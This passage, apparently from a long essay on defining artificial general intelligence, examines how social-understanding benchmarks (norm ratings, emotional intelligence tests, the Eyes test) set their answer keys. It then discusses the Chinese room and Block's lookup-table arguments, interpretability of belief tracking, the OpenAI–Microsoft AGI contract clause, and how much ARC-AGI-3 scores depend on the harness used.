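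Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, found a similar effect in real data. They used 555 Americans' ratings, from 0 to 9, of how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. For each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, they averaged about 40 people's ratings, then measured how far each person and each model was from the averages. GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96% to 99% of them.

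But the people gave their own ratings, while the researchers asked the models to estimate the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that someone who rates a behaviour as appropriate is reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is partly true, but a man who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema may know that other people disapprove. It would have been fairer to ask the people to estimate the average too.

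The models also made strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate reading in church 2.7, but they rated it 6.4, perhaps because many of them pictured a Bible or a hymn book. It estimated 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. A system can therefore be closer to the norm on average than anyone in the sample and still misjudge situations that almost any adult would find easy.

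### Six models and five tests of emotional intelligence

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports the best-known result of this kind. Six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, each took five published tests ten times. They averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original studies had averaged 56%. Knowing the majority's answer can't directly explain the models' scores, because none of the tests used the majority's answer as the correct one.

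| Test | Question | Basis of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What would be most effective? | Experts' judgement | 52 | 78 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What does the character feel? | Appraisal theory | 60 | 78 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions does the character feel? | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67 | 85 |
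| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What would you think? | Theory of helpful and harmful ways to cope | 56 | 86 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What would you do? | Theory of conflict management | 45 | 75 |

The models outscored people by 18 points on the two tests about recognising feelings and by 30 points on the two that ask what "you" would think or do. One likely reason is that people answered the second kind honestly. In one item, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. One option is to think that your boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting. Someone who really would think that loses credit for choosing it, even if they know the thought won't help. A model has no boss and can simply choose the recommended thought.

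The human scores came from old samples, mostly students. For another part of the study, Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. The gap is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 25 points, but still large.

The models may have seen some of the items in training, since the original papers made several of the tests public. But they scored highest on the regulation test, and copyright restricts publication of its items, so memory is unlikely to fully explain their scores. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which people found about as hard as the originals overall, though some were much easier or harder.

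The result is good evidence that these models could apply what psychologists say about emotions to short written cases. It doesn't show that they understood any particular person better than her friends do. Schlegel and colleagues say that their scenarios were clearer than real conversations, and that both the tests and the models' training text were largely Western.

The 2026 Psychiatric Times commentary *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* accepts that chatbots beat people on such tests but says they often misread emotional cues in real conversations, especially with people who have psychiatric symptoms. Other tests can also give a different impression. *Consensus-Driven Multi-Agent Cognitive Reasoning*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, describes models as still limited in emotional intelligence and cites EmoBench, a benchmark that requires inferring hidden intentions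 and feelings. Scores for the leading models of late 2026 on Schlegel and colleagues' five tests are hard to find.

### What a scowl means

Designers of picture-based tests often assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for six common emotions and found that facial expressions are linked to emotions much more weakly than most people believe. People make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but in an analysis of 47 studies cited in the review, the expected face appeared in only about 19% of emotional events on average, and in no more than 25% for any one emotion. Of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, only eight smiled in the way that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which people often take as a sign of real happiness. All eight were interacting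 with someone at the time.

To infer anger from a scowl, an observer also needs to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Most studies don't report this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man is angry 10% of the time, scowls 25% of the time when angry, and scowls 5% of the time when he isn't. He scowls in anger 2.5% of the time and for other reasons 4.5% of the time, so only about 36% of his scowls express anger. A system that labelled every scowl as anger would be wrong about the other 64%, yet it could get full marks on a test whose designers also assumed that a scowl means anger.

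Context helps people judge emotions from faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors given detailed scenarios used varied facial expressions for the same emotion, and that viewers judged the photographs differently when they also read the scenario. A photograph alone may not contain enough information to determine the right answer.

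*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides evidence that faces are more informative than Barrett and colleagues suggest. Researchers showed 2,185 emotional videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan. They could predict the average feeling a video produced very accurately from the average facial reaction to it, and facial movements had largely the same meanings in all three regions. But individuals varied a lot. The two findings are compatible because averaging removes the differences between people. A system might know very well how audiences react to a film and still be unable to tell what one viewer is feeling. Scoring a model against average ratings, as in the Johns Hopkins video study, measures its agreement with the typical observer, who may also misjudge that viewer.

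### The Eyes test

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes. For each, the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. More than 1,500 studies have used it, often as a measure of theory of mind.

The photographs in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test came from magazines, and the test's designers chose the correct word for each one. According to The Transmitter's *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, written by critics who reviewed the research, the designers then showed each item to eight judges. They kept an item if at least five judges chose the intended word and no more than two chose the same wrong one. Otherwise, they changed the options and tried again with new judges. They then gave 40 items to 225 people and kept the 36 on which at least half chose the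 intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. The answer key therefore combines the designers' opinions with a majority vote, and nobody checked it against what the people in the photographs were feeling.

Much of the agreement seems to come from giving people four options to choose from. When researchers in a 2019 study asked people to describe the eyes in their own words, fewer than 10% of the answers were similar in meaning to the correct one, compared with about 70% correct on the usual multiple-choice version. For one photograph, people who saw no options rated the expression as positive on average. When the options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", many people choose "distrustful", which the designers count as correct, but they may be choosing it only because the other words fit even less well.

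Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed nine large sets of results. If the 36 items measured one ability, people who did well on some items would tend to do well on the others. The correlations between items were generally weak, and a model with a single underlying ability fitted none of the sets well. In each of the six sets that recorded which words people chose, at least two items no longer met the designers' standard for agreement.

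Skill with words is also a problem. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that scores on a short version of the test were strongly related to vocabulary. In Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, 640 students also rated how well each word described the picture, and on a quarter of the items they rated a wrong word about as highly as the correct one.

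Murphy and Hall defended the test, and its critics replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025). Murphy and Hall argued that the critics had confused poor reporting with poor validity and had given too little weight to how scores relate to other measures. Their first argument is fair, because a study that reports no evidence of validity doesn't show that the test is invalid. But that argument doesn't answer the complaint about how the designers chose the correct words.

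That complaint also applies to comparisons with AI. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with results from 17,680 people. The average person scored 71% and GPT-4o scored 90%. When Akben and colleagues instead took the most popular answer in groups of people, accuracy rose to an estimated 99.8%, which they attribute to the wisdom of crowds. But the test's designers had kept only items on which most people chose the intended word, so the most popular answer in a large group of similar people will match the key almost automatically. The 99.8% score is therefore very weak evidence of whether crowds can read eyes, and GPT-4o's 90% may largely reflect knowledge of which word most people would pick.

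### When the majority is somewhere else

An answer key based on a vote can change when different people vote. In a Chinese study of the Eyes test that Higgins and colleagues describe, more than 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word for one item and fewer than 30% chose the intended one, so the researchers changed the key. Under the original key, a system that agreed with most people in the study would have lost the point.

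Barrett and colleagues give examples of larger differences. Americans tend to see a wide-eyed, gasping face as frightened, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as angry or threatening. A quick raise of the eyebrows can mean "yes" in Samoa, while in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other. Testers can deal with such differences by writing a separate answer key for each population and telling the system which one applies. In ordinary life, however, a good guest in an unfamiliar country has to work out which customs apply without being told.

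People who share a country and a language can also misread each other. Psychologists have often described autism as a deficit in theory of mind. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012) argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, and calls this the double empathy problem. Autistic people often lack insight into what non-autistic people think, but the reverse is also true, and non-autistic people's guesses about autistic people are often "wildly inaccurate". Milton thinks these breakdowns are more jarring for non-autistic people because they are unusual for them, while autistic people experience them often. He adds that non-autistic people can resolve the matter for themselves by deciding that the problem lies in the autistic person, but autistic people don't get that relief.

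Milton also objects to the idea that a social situation has a fixed subtext for people to read or miss. He thinks the people involved create it as they interact. If a colleague who usually says exactly what she means responds to the man's invitation by mentioning that her mother is staying all week, she may be waiting to hear whether they can both come. A tester who accepts only "she is declining" as correct has assumed that she talks the way most people do.

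Milton's paper is a short theoretical argument, and researchers still dispute how well the evidence supports it. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026) reports that he gave a keynote on the current evidence at a meeting of the International Society for Autism Research. Whether or not the argument proves right about autism, it identifies a real weakness in answer keys set by majority. If 95 people in a hundred read a remark one way and five read it another way, the key marks the five as wrong, even if they read each other's remarks correctly. A demographically representative human sample, such as the one Google DeepMind's scheme requires, doesn't solve this, because the majority's reading still determines the key.

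The Eyes test also has a circularity problem. Its designers offered the lower average score of 15 autistic participants as evidence that it measured theory of mind. Other researchers then used autistic people's lower scores as evidence that they lacked theory of mind. The Transmitter suggests the scores could have another explanation, since some autistic people find eye contact very uncomfortable and may dislike looking at the pictures.

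### When intelligent people fail

General intelligence doesn't seem to require understanding context, subtext and social cues as most people do. Some people design bridges or prove theorems but regularly miss hints that their colleagues find obvious, and it would be absurd to conclude that they lack general intelligence.

The best reply is that a definition of AGI can describe what people can do collectively without requiring all of it from each person. Plenty of intelligent people speak only one language, but a system that could handle only English would still lack part of the human range. Similarly, a machine that could never take a hint would be unable to do many things that people can do, but this implies nothing about the intelligence of a person who can't take hints. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard already works partly like this, since very few people could earn all 100 points.

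This reply works, but it changes what the criterion means. "General" now describes how much of the human range a machine covers, so a machine, like a person, could fail the criterion and still be highly intelligent in the sense we use for people.

Defending the criterion by appealing to the range of human social understanding also makes it harder to meet. That range includes how autistic people understand one another and what Trobriand Islanders see in a gasping face, so a test of it can't rely on one majority's answers. The test would need answer keys from several groups and a separate score for each, and a system with full marks on the majority's key could still fail on the others.

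## Whether passing the tests shows understanding

Suppose testers agreed on fair answer keys for several groups of people, and a system got full marks on all of them. Anyone who concluded that the system understood social situations would be relying on an argument roughly like this:

1. The system gave the right answers on the test.
2. A system that gives the right answers on the test would also respond well in the many similar situations that the test leaves out.
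3. A system that responds well in all those situations understands them.
4. So the system understands them.

The argument that passing a test shows understanding assumes that a system that passes will also respond well in other situations, and that a system that responds well understands. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, sets out a similar argument for the Turing test. Whether a system has passed depends on the answer key. The first assumption is a prediction that experiments can refute, as Ullman's altered false-belief stories did for the models of early 2023. The second is harder to check, and the two best-known objections to it are thought experiments.

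### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle considered a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about things a story left unsaid. They had given it general information about restaurants. If a story described a man who stormed out without paying after his hamburger arrived burned to a crisp, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

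In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself following a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand the story either.

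The systems reply, as Searle called it, holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the man, the rule book and the scratch paper together understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. To the objection that a subsystem inside the man understands Chinese, Searle replied that it would have only the rule that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the man, as an English speaker, knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He accused his critics of assuming the point in dispute, that giving the right answers is enough for understanding.

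That accusation is fair, but Searle makes an assumption too. If asked in English whether he understands the symbols, the man says no. If asked in Chinese, he presumably says yes, because the rules have him answer as a native speaker would. Searle treats the English answer as a report and the Chinese one as mere symbol manipulation. He may be right, but a defender of the systems reply would say that the two answers come from different systems, and the thought experiment doesn't rule that out.

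Searle thought that machines could understand, since he regarded the brain as one, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might understand as we do. He denied only that running the right program could be enough. He argued that adding cameras and moving limbs would make no difference, because the man in the room would just receive and send more symbols. On this view, no behavioural test can establish understanding, whether it uses text, video or live conversation. Searle also couldn't say which features of the brain produce understanding, so he offered no other way to check for it.

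### A machine with every reply stored

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the same step by imagining a simple machine. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

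The machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block argued that some ways of producing sensible behaviour involve no intelligence, so such behaviour can't be sufficient for intelligence. He didn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do, and he accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

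An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself assumed 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, and calculated (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what "intelligent" means.

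Shieber accepts this but asks what success in a real conversation would show. He estimates that the universe can store at most about 10^120 bits, and generously rounds this up to 10^200. A table of stored replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so even a table that large would cover only conversations of about 670 bits. At roughly five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A machine that reliably kept up longer conversations would have to do something other than look up stored replies.

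Shieber also calculates how many conversations a judge would need. Suppose a machine counts as generally capable if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge draws a thousand conversations at random, a machine below that standard has about one chance in 10^27 of responding sensibly in more than three-quarters of the thousand.

This calculation requires a random sample, but social benchmarks contain only items that someone was able to write and that have reasonably clear answers. The argument from size doesn't help with them either. The yes-or-no answer key to the test of 600 indirect replies that Ruis and colleagues used takes up 600 bits, which would fit in a text message. A model that had memorised it would be a small version of Block's machine. Even without memorised answers, a system can rely on shortcuts, as the programs that beat the Winograd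 challenge probably did.

Open conversation is better evidence, but philosophers disagree about what it is evidence of. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson describes a common reply to Searle, which is that Searle encourages us to picture a program as simple as a giant lookup table. On this view, if a compact, efficient program could converse as well as a person, we would have to explain its ability, presumably in terms of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but doesn't commit himself to it. It implies that two programs with identical behaviour could differ in whether they had a mind just because one was vastly larger.

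Block had already pointed out that anyone who adds a condition about size has conceded that a machine's inner workings matter. He also imagined a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thought this computer arguably wouldn't be intelligent either, although it needs no table. This example is less convincing, because a simulation that detailed would reproduce the steps your brain takes to reach an answer, and many people would call that thinking.

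### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Many current sceptics focus on whether a system will do as well elsewhere as it did on the test. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a maths problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details, like the kiwis' size, made models do much worse.

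Mitchell also describes a neural network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. She adds that people who write tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet. The skin study dates from 2018 and the kiwi problem from 2025 or earlier, so they are evidence that a system can give right answers for the wrong reasons, but they don't show how often current models do so.

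*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how often models pass tests of concepts they don't understand. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person would, it may answer those questions correctly and still not have the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the villages with fake fronts. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't follow it and, when asked, recognised that they didn't rhyme.

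Researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Some of the examples for psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled these examples.

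The models failed 40% of the time both at writing examples and at editing them. They misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 100%. In a separate check, models judged examples they had written themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the small reasoning model o3-mini did so in less than 2%.

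The main weakness of the study is that no people took the test, so we can't tell how unusual a 40% failure rate is. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of the money or effort already put into it) and then fail to spot it in a story. The questions about Mary's mouldy chips are better evidence of the same pattern, because people answered them too and were far more consistent than GPT-4o.

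The rates are also out of date, since the models come from 2024 and early 2025, but the argument about exams still applies to newer models.

### What nobody demands of people

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't have to meet. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their remark that with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We judge by how people talk, act and solve problems, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

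According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discovery. They conclude that leading models have already reached the first two, which is more than we ask of most people. They acknowledge that models make things up, but reply that people have false memories and biases and are still considered intelligent.

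In 1980, Searle responded to the argument that we judge other people's understanding only by their behavior. He said the question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a more useful answer in the comments at Daily Nous. When we judge that a colleague understands, we also know that she is human and probably works much as we do. Similarly, a glance is enough to tell us the fruit in a shop was grown, but it wouldn't be if we knew many people were making convincing fakes. So Maudlin thinks that knowing how a system came about is relevant evidence, not a bias.

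Maudlin is right that the same answer can be stronger evidence about a person than about a chatbot. But this means only that we need more evidence from the chatbot, not that it lacks understanding. Maudlin thinks behaviour is not enough evidence that present-day computers understand. He also thinks Block's table shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, and that the table's impossible size doesn't matter.

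Pointing out that people make mistakes too doesn't fully answer Mancoridis and colleagues, who worry that exams catch human mistakes but may miss a machine's. But a strange mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued from optical illusions. Both points are reasons to test what a system does with a concept directly, instead of inferring it from a good definition or dismissing the system after one absurd answer.

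### Looking inside a model

Researchers can change part of a language model's internal processing to see how its answer changes, which we can't do with a person. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used simple stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

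Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story and links the labels that belong together. To answer the question about Carla, it would first find the label "second drink" and then look up which drink that was.

To check this, they wrote a matching story with different drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla goes first and pours tea. They copied the model's internal state, just before it answered, from the tea story into its run on the coffee story. If the copied state contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, which is the wrong answer for both stories. Llama 3 70B answered "beer" when they copied the state from its middle layers and "tea" when they copied it from later layers. The pattern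 was consistent across eighty pairs of stories.

If the story stated that one character could watch the other, the model used another label to retrieve what the watched character had done and add it to the watcher's beliefs.

This is strong evidence that the model doesn't just recall the answer to a familiar plot, since a stored answer would not change to "beer". It also helps show that the model differs from Block's machine. But the stories were very simple, and the researchers used only ones that the model already answered correctly. The stories also stated who could see whom, which people usually have to work out for themselves.

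The mechanism may also be simpler than a grasp of belief. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that someone could predict where Sally will look from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found also handles outdated photographs, which suggests that it may not depend on attributing beliefs.

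Evidence from inside a model can also reveal weaknesses, which a tester could use to predict where the model will fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues found signals inside two small models for what characters in a story believed. Changing these signals changed the models' answers, even on other tasks, so the models were using them. But the signals shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while those for what was true in the story were fairly stable.

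None of this would persuade Searle, because the man in his Chinese room could follow a rule about first and second drinks without knowing that the symbols referred to drinks.

### Judging by what a system can do

Google DeepMind's frameworks avoid the dispute because they do not infer understanding from behaviour. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* defines a system's abilities by what it can accomplish, regardless of how. A high score for social cognition means that a system can interpret social situations and respond appropriately, whether or not it has a mind that grasps them. People who disagree about the Chinese room could therefore accept the same result.

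Whether a system will do as well outside the test then matters even more, so Burnell and colleagues ask for several kinds of task and answer format for each ability, and for an estimate of how much the results vary when a system repeats a task. They also say these tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will actually do.

Some critics think that a definition based on abilities leaves out something essential. An older opinion essay, Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that handling context well takes judgement, and that a system has judgement only if it cares about the world and has something at stake in it. Its example is childcare, which we entrust to adults. A child left in charge who let something terrible happen might protest, "But I did everything you said!", whereas an adult is supposed to notice what matters even if nobody mentioned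 it.

Testers could check whether a system notices such things by giving it incomplete instructions and seeing how it handles what they leave out. Whether it cares is a separate question. A system that always coped without caring would have the ability in DeepMind's sense but would lack judgement in the essay's sense. Parents might still want a babysitter who cares, partly because caring is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour in an unforeseen emergency.

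A definition can ignore how a system works, but testers would be unwise to. The network that relied on rulers was highly accurate. Its accuracy did not show that it might fail on photographs without rulers, so someone had to investigate how it reached its answers.

### What becomes of the social criterion

If understanding is an inner state of the kind Searle had in mind, no test can show whether a system meets the social criterion. A system might recognise every polite refusal and answer it tactfully, and Searle would still say that it understood nothing unless it had the right causal powers. If Congress passed a law with this meaning of "understand", neither companies nor regulators could prove whether a system qualified as general AI. Block's version is slightly easier to apply, because researchers can look inside a system and rule out a table of stored replies.

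If understanding means robust behaviour, tests can show whether a system understands within a stated range of situations. Suppose a system correctly takes "My mother's staying with us all week" as a refusal of the housewarming invitation. Testers could move the mother's visit to the following week and see whether the system still assumes that the colleague isn't coming. They could put the colleague's remark in a long email about something else, without asking what it means, and see whether the system counts her among the guests. They could also make the colleague someone who always says exactly what she means. They would have to decide beforehand how many mistakes to allow and which people to compare the system with. A system that passed could still fail in a situation they hadn't thought of.

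Definitions based on paid work, such as OpenAI's, lose little without the word "understand", since they already cover whatever social ability the work requires. It is harder to drop from Boyington's lists, which use it to separate AGI from present-day AI.

If a definition of AGI drops the word "understanding" and its remaining tasks are too narrow, it can leave out social skills. A definition based on paid work, for example, might not cover consoling a neighbour or turning down an invitation kindly. The drafters could add those tasks by name and say how well a system has to do them.

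## Who gets to say that general intelligence has been reached

A definition of general intelligence can list tasks and pass marks but leave open who announces that a system has met them. For almost seven years, billions of dollars depended on the answer under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return it got exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI needed money for computing power, but it had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, so it kept AGI out of the deal.

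The companies therefore had to define AGI. Their contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition uses nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Someone still had to judge which work counts and when a system outperforms people at most of it. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave this job to the six members of its nonprofit board.

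In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and four days later the company announced his return with new directors. GeekWire describes messages in which Altman ran possible directors past Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered "No" to one name, and its chief technology officer wrote "Strong strong no" about a candidate. Microsoft had no seat on the board, yet it had a say in choosing directors who could end its rights by declaring AGI. The messages GeekWire quotes don't mention the AGI clause, and Microsoft had many other reasons to care who ran a company it had invested billions in.

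### A threshold of $100 billion

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a more concrete standard. Under a 2023 agreement, as Willison recounts, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition to the original standard, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

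The profit target is a sensible term for an investment contract. It kept Microsoft's rights in force until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full, and profit is easier to measure than intelligence. But it is a strange definition of general intelligence, because software that only chose advertisements could meet it, while a system that could do every office job might miss it if competitors sold equally good systems for next to nothing. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so under this definition AGI was probably years away, whatever the technology could do.

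Microsoft had already projected a similar sum in January 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion it had put into OpenAI, according to trial testimony reported by GeekWire. The similarity doesn't show that the threshold came from the memo.

### From a panel to fixed dates

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide, and Microsoft worried that it might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

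The panel could block a premature claim, but it could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel agreed that AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to want early confirmation and Microsoft a reason to want it late. The announcement named no panel members and gave no criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published three weeks later, asked how the experts would decide.

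Those responsible for deciding whether AGI had been reached under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may never have had to do so. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI.

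| What Microsoft received | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. Even with excellent lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, the two companies settled on dates after trying a verbal definition, a profit target and a panel.

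Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the meaning of AGI either. He accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so the concept was central to the case. But The Information reported that direct discussion of it was avoided at the trial. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and treated it as a dispute about broken promises.

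### Announcing the "AGI era"

Brockman could therefore speak freely about AGI when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term and had nothing to lose by using it.

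A year earlier, the same remarks would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to cut Microsoft off. By September 2026, they could help to sell Astra without legal consequences. Jensen Huang, who announced a few days later that AGI had arrived, runs an AI chip supplier that is a major partner of OpenAI. Benefiting from the claim doesn't make either man wrong, but such a claim needs a test that others can check, and neither man gave one.

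Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### One model with two scores

The closest thing to a test in Brockman's case was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work on learning efficiency. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Leading models had recently done very badly on it. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 0.5%.

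OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another one (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software around a model that controls what tools the model can use and what it remembers (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

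A puzzle takes many separate requests to the model. Under the standard harness, Astra carried forward only its own written notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed histories that grew too long. Without that earlier reasoning, a model may have to work things out again, and its notes might leave out a clue that later turns out to matter. The whole test also cost less with the Provider Adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, perhaps because Astra could reuse earlier work.

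OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, OpenAI said it had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly on small games. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol finished all six levels. Strands Agents reports that the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 30.16% to 99.95% with Strands' own harness. Its developers have an interest in crediting the harness, but the result fits the others.

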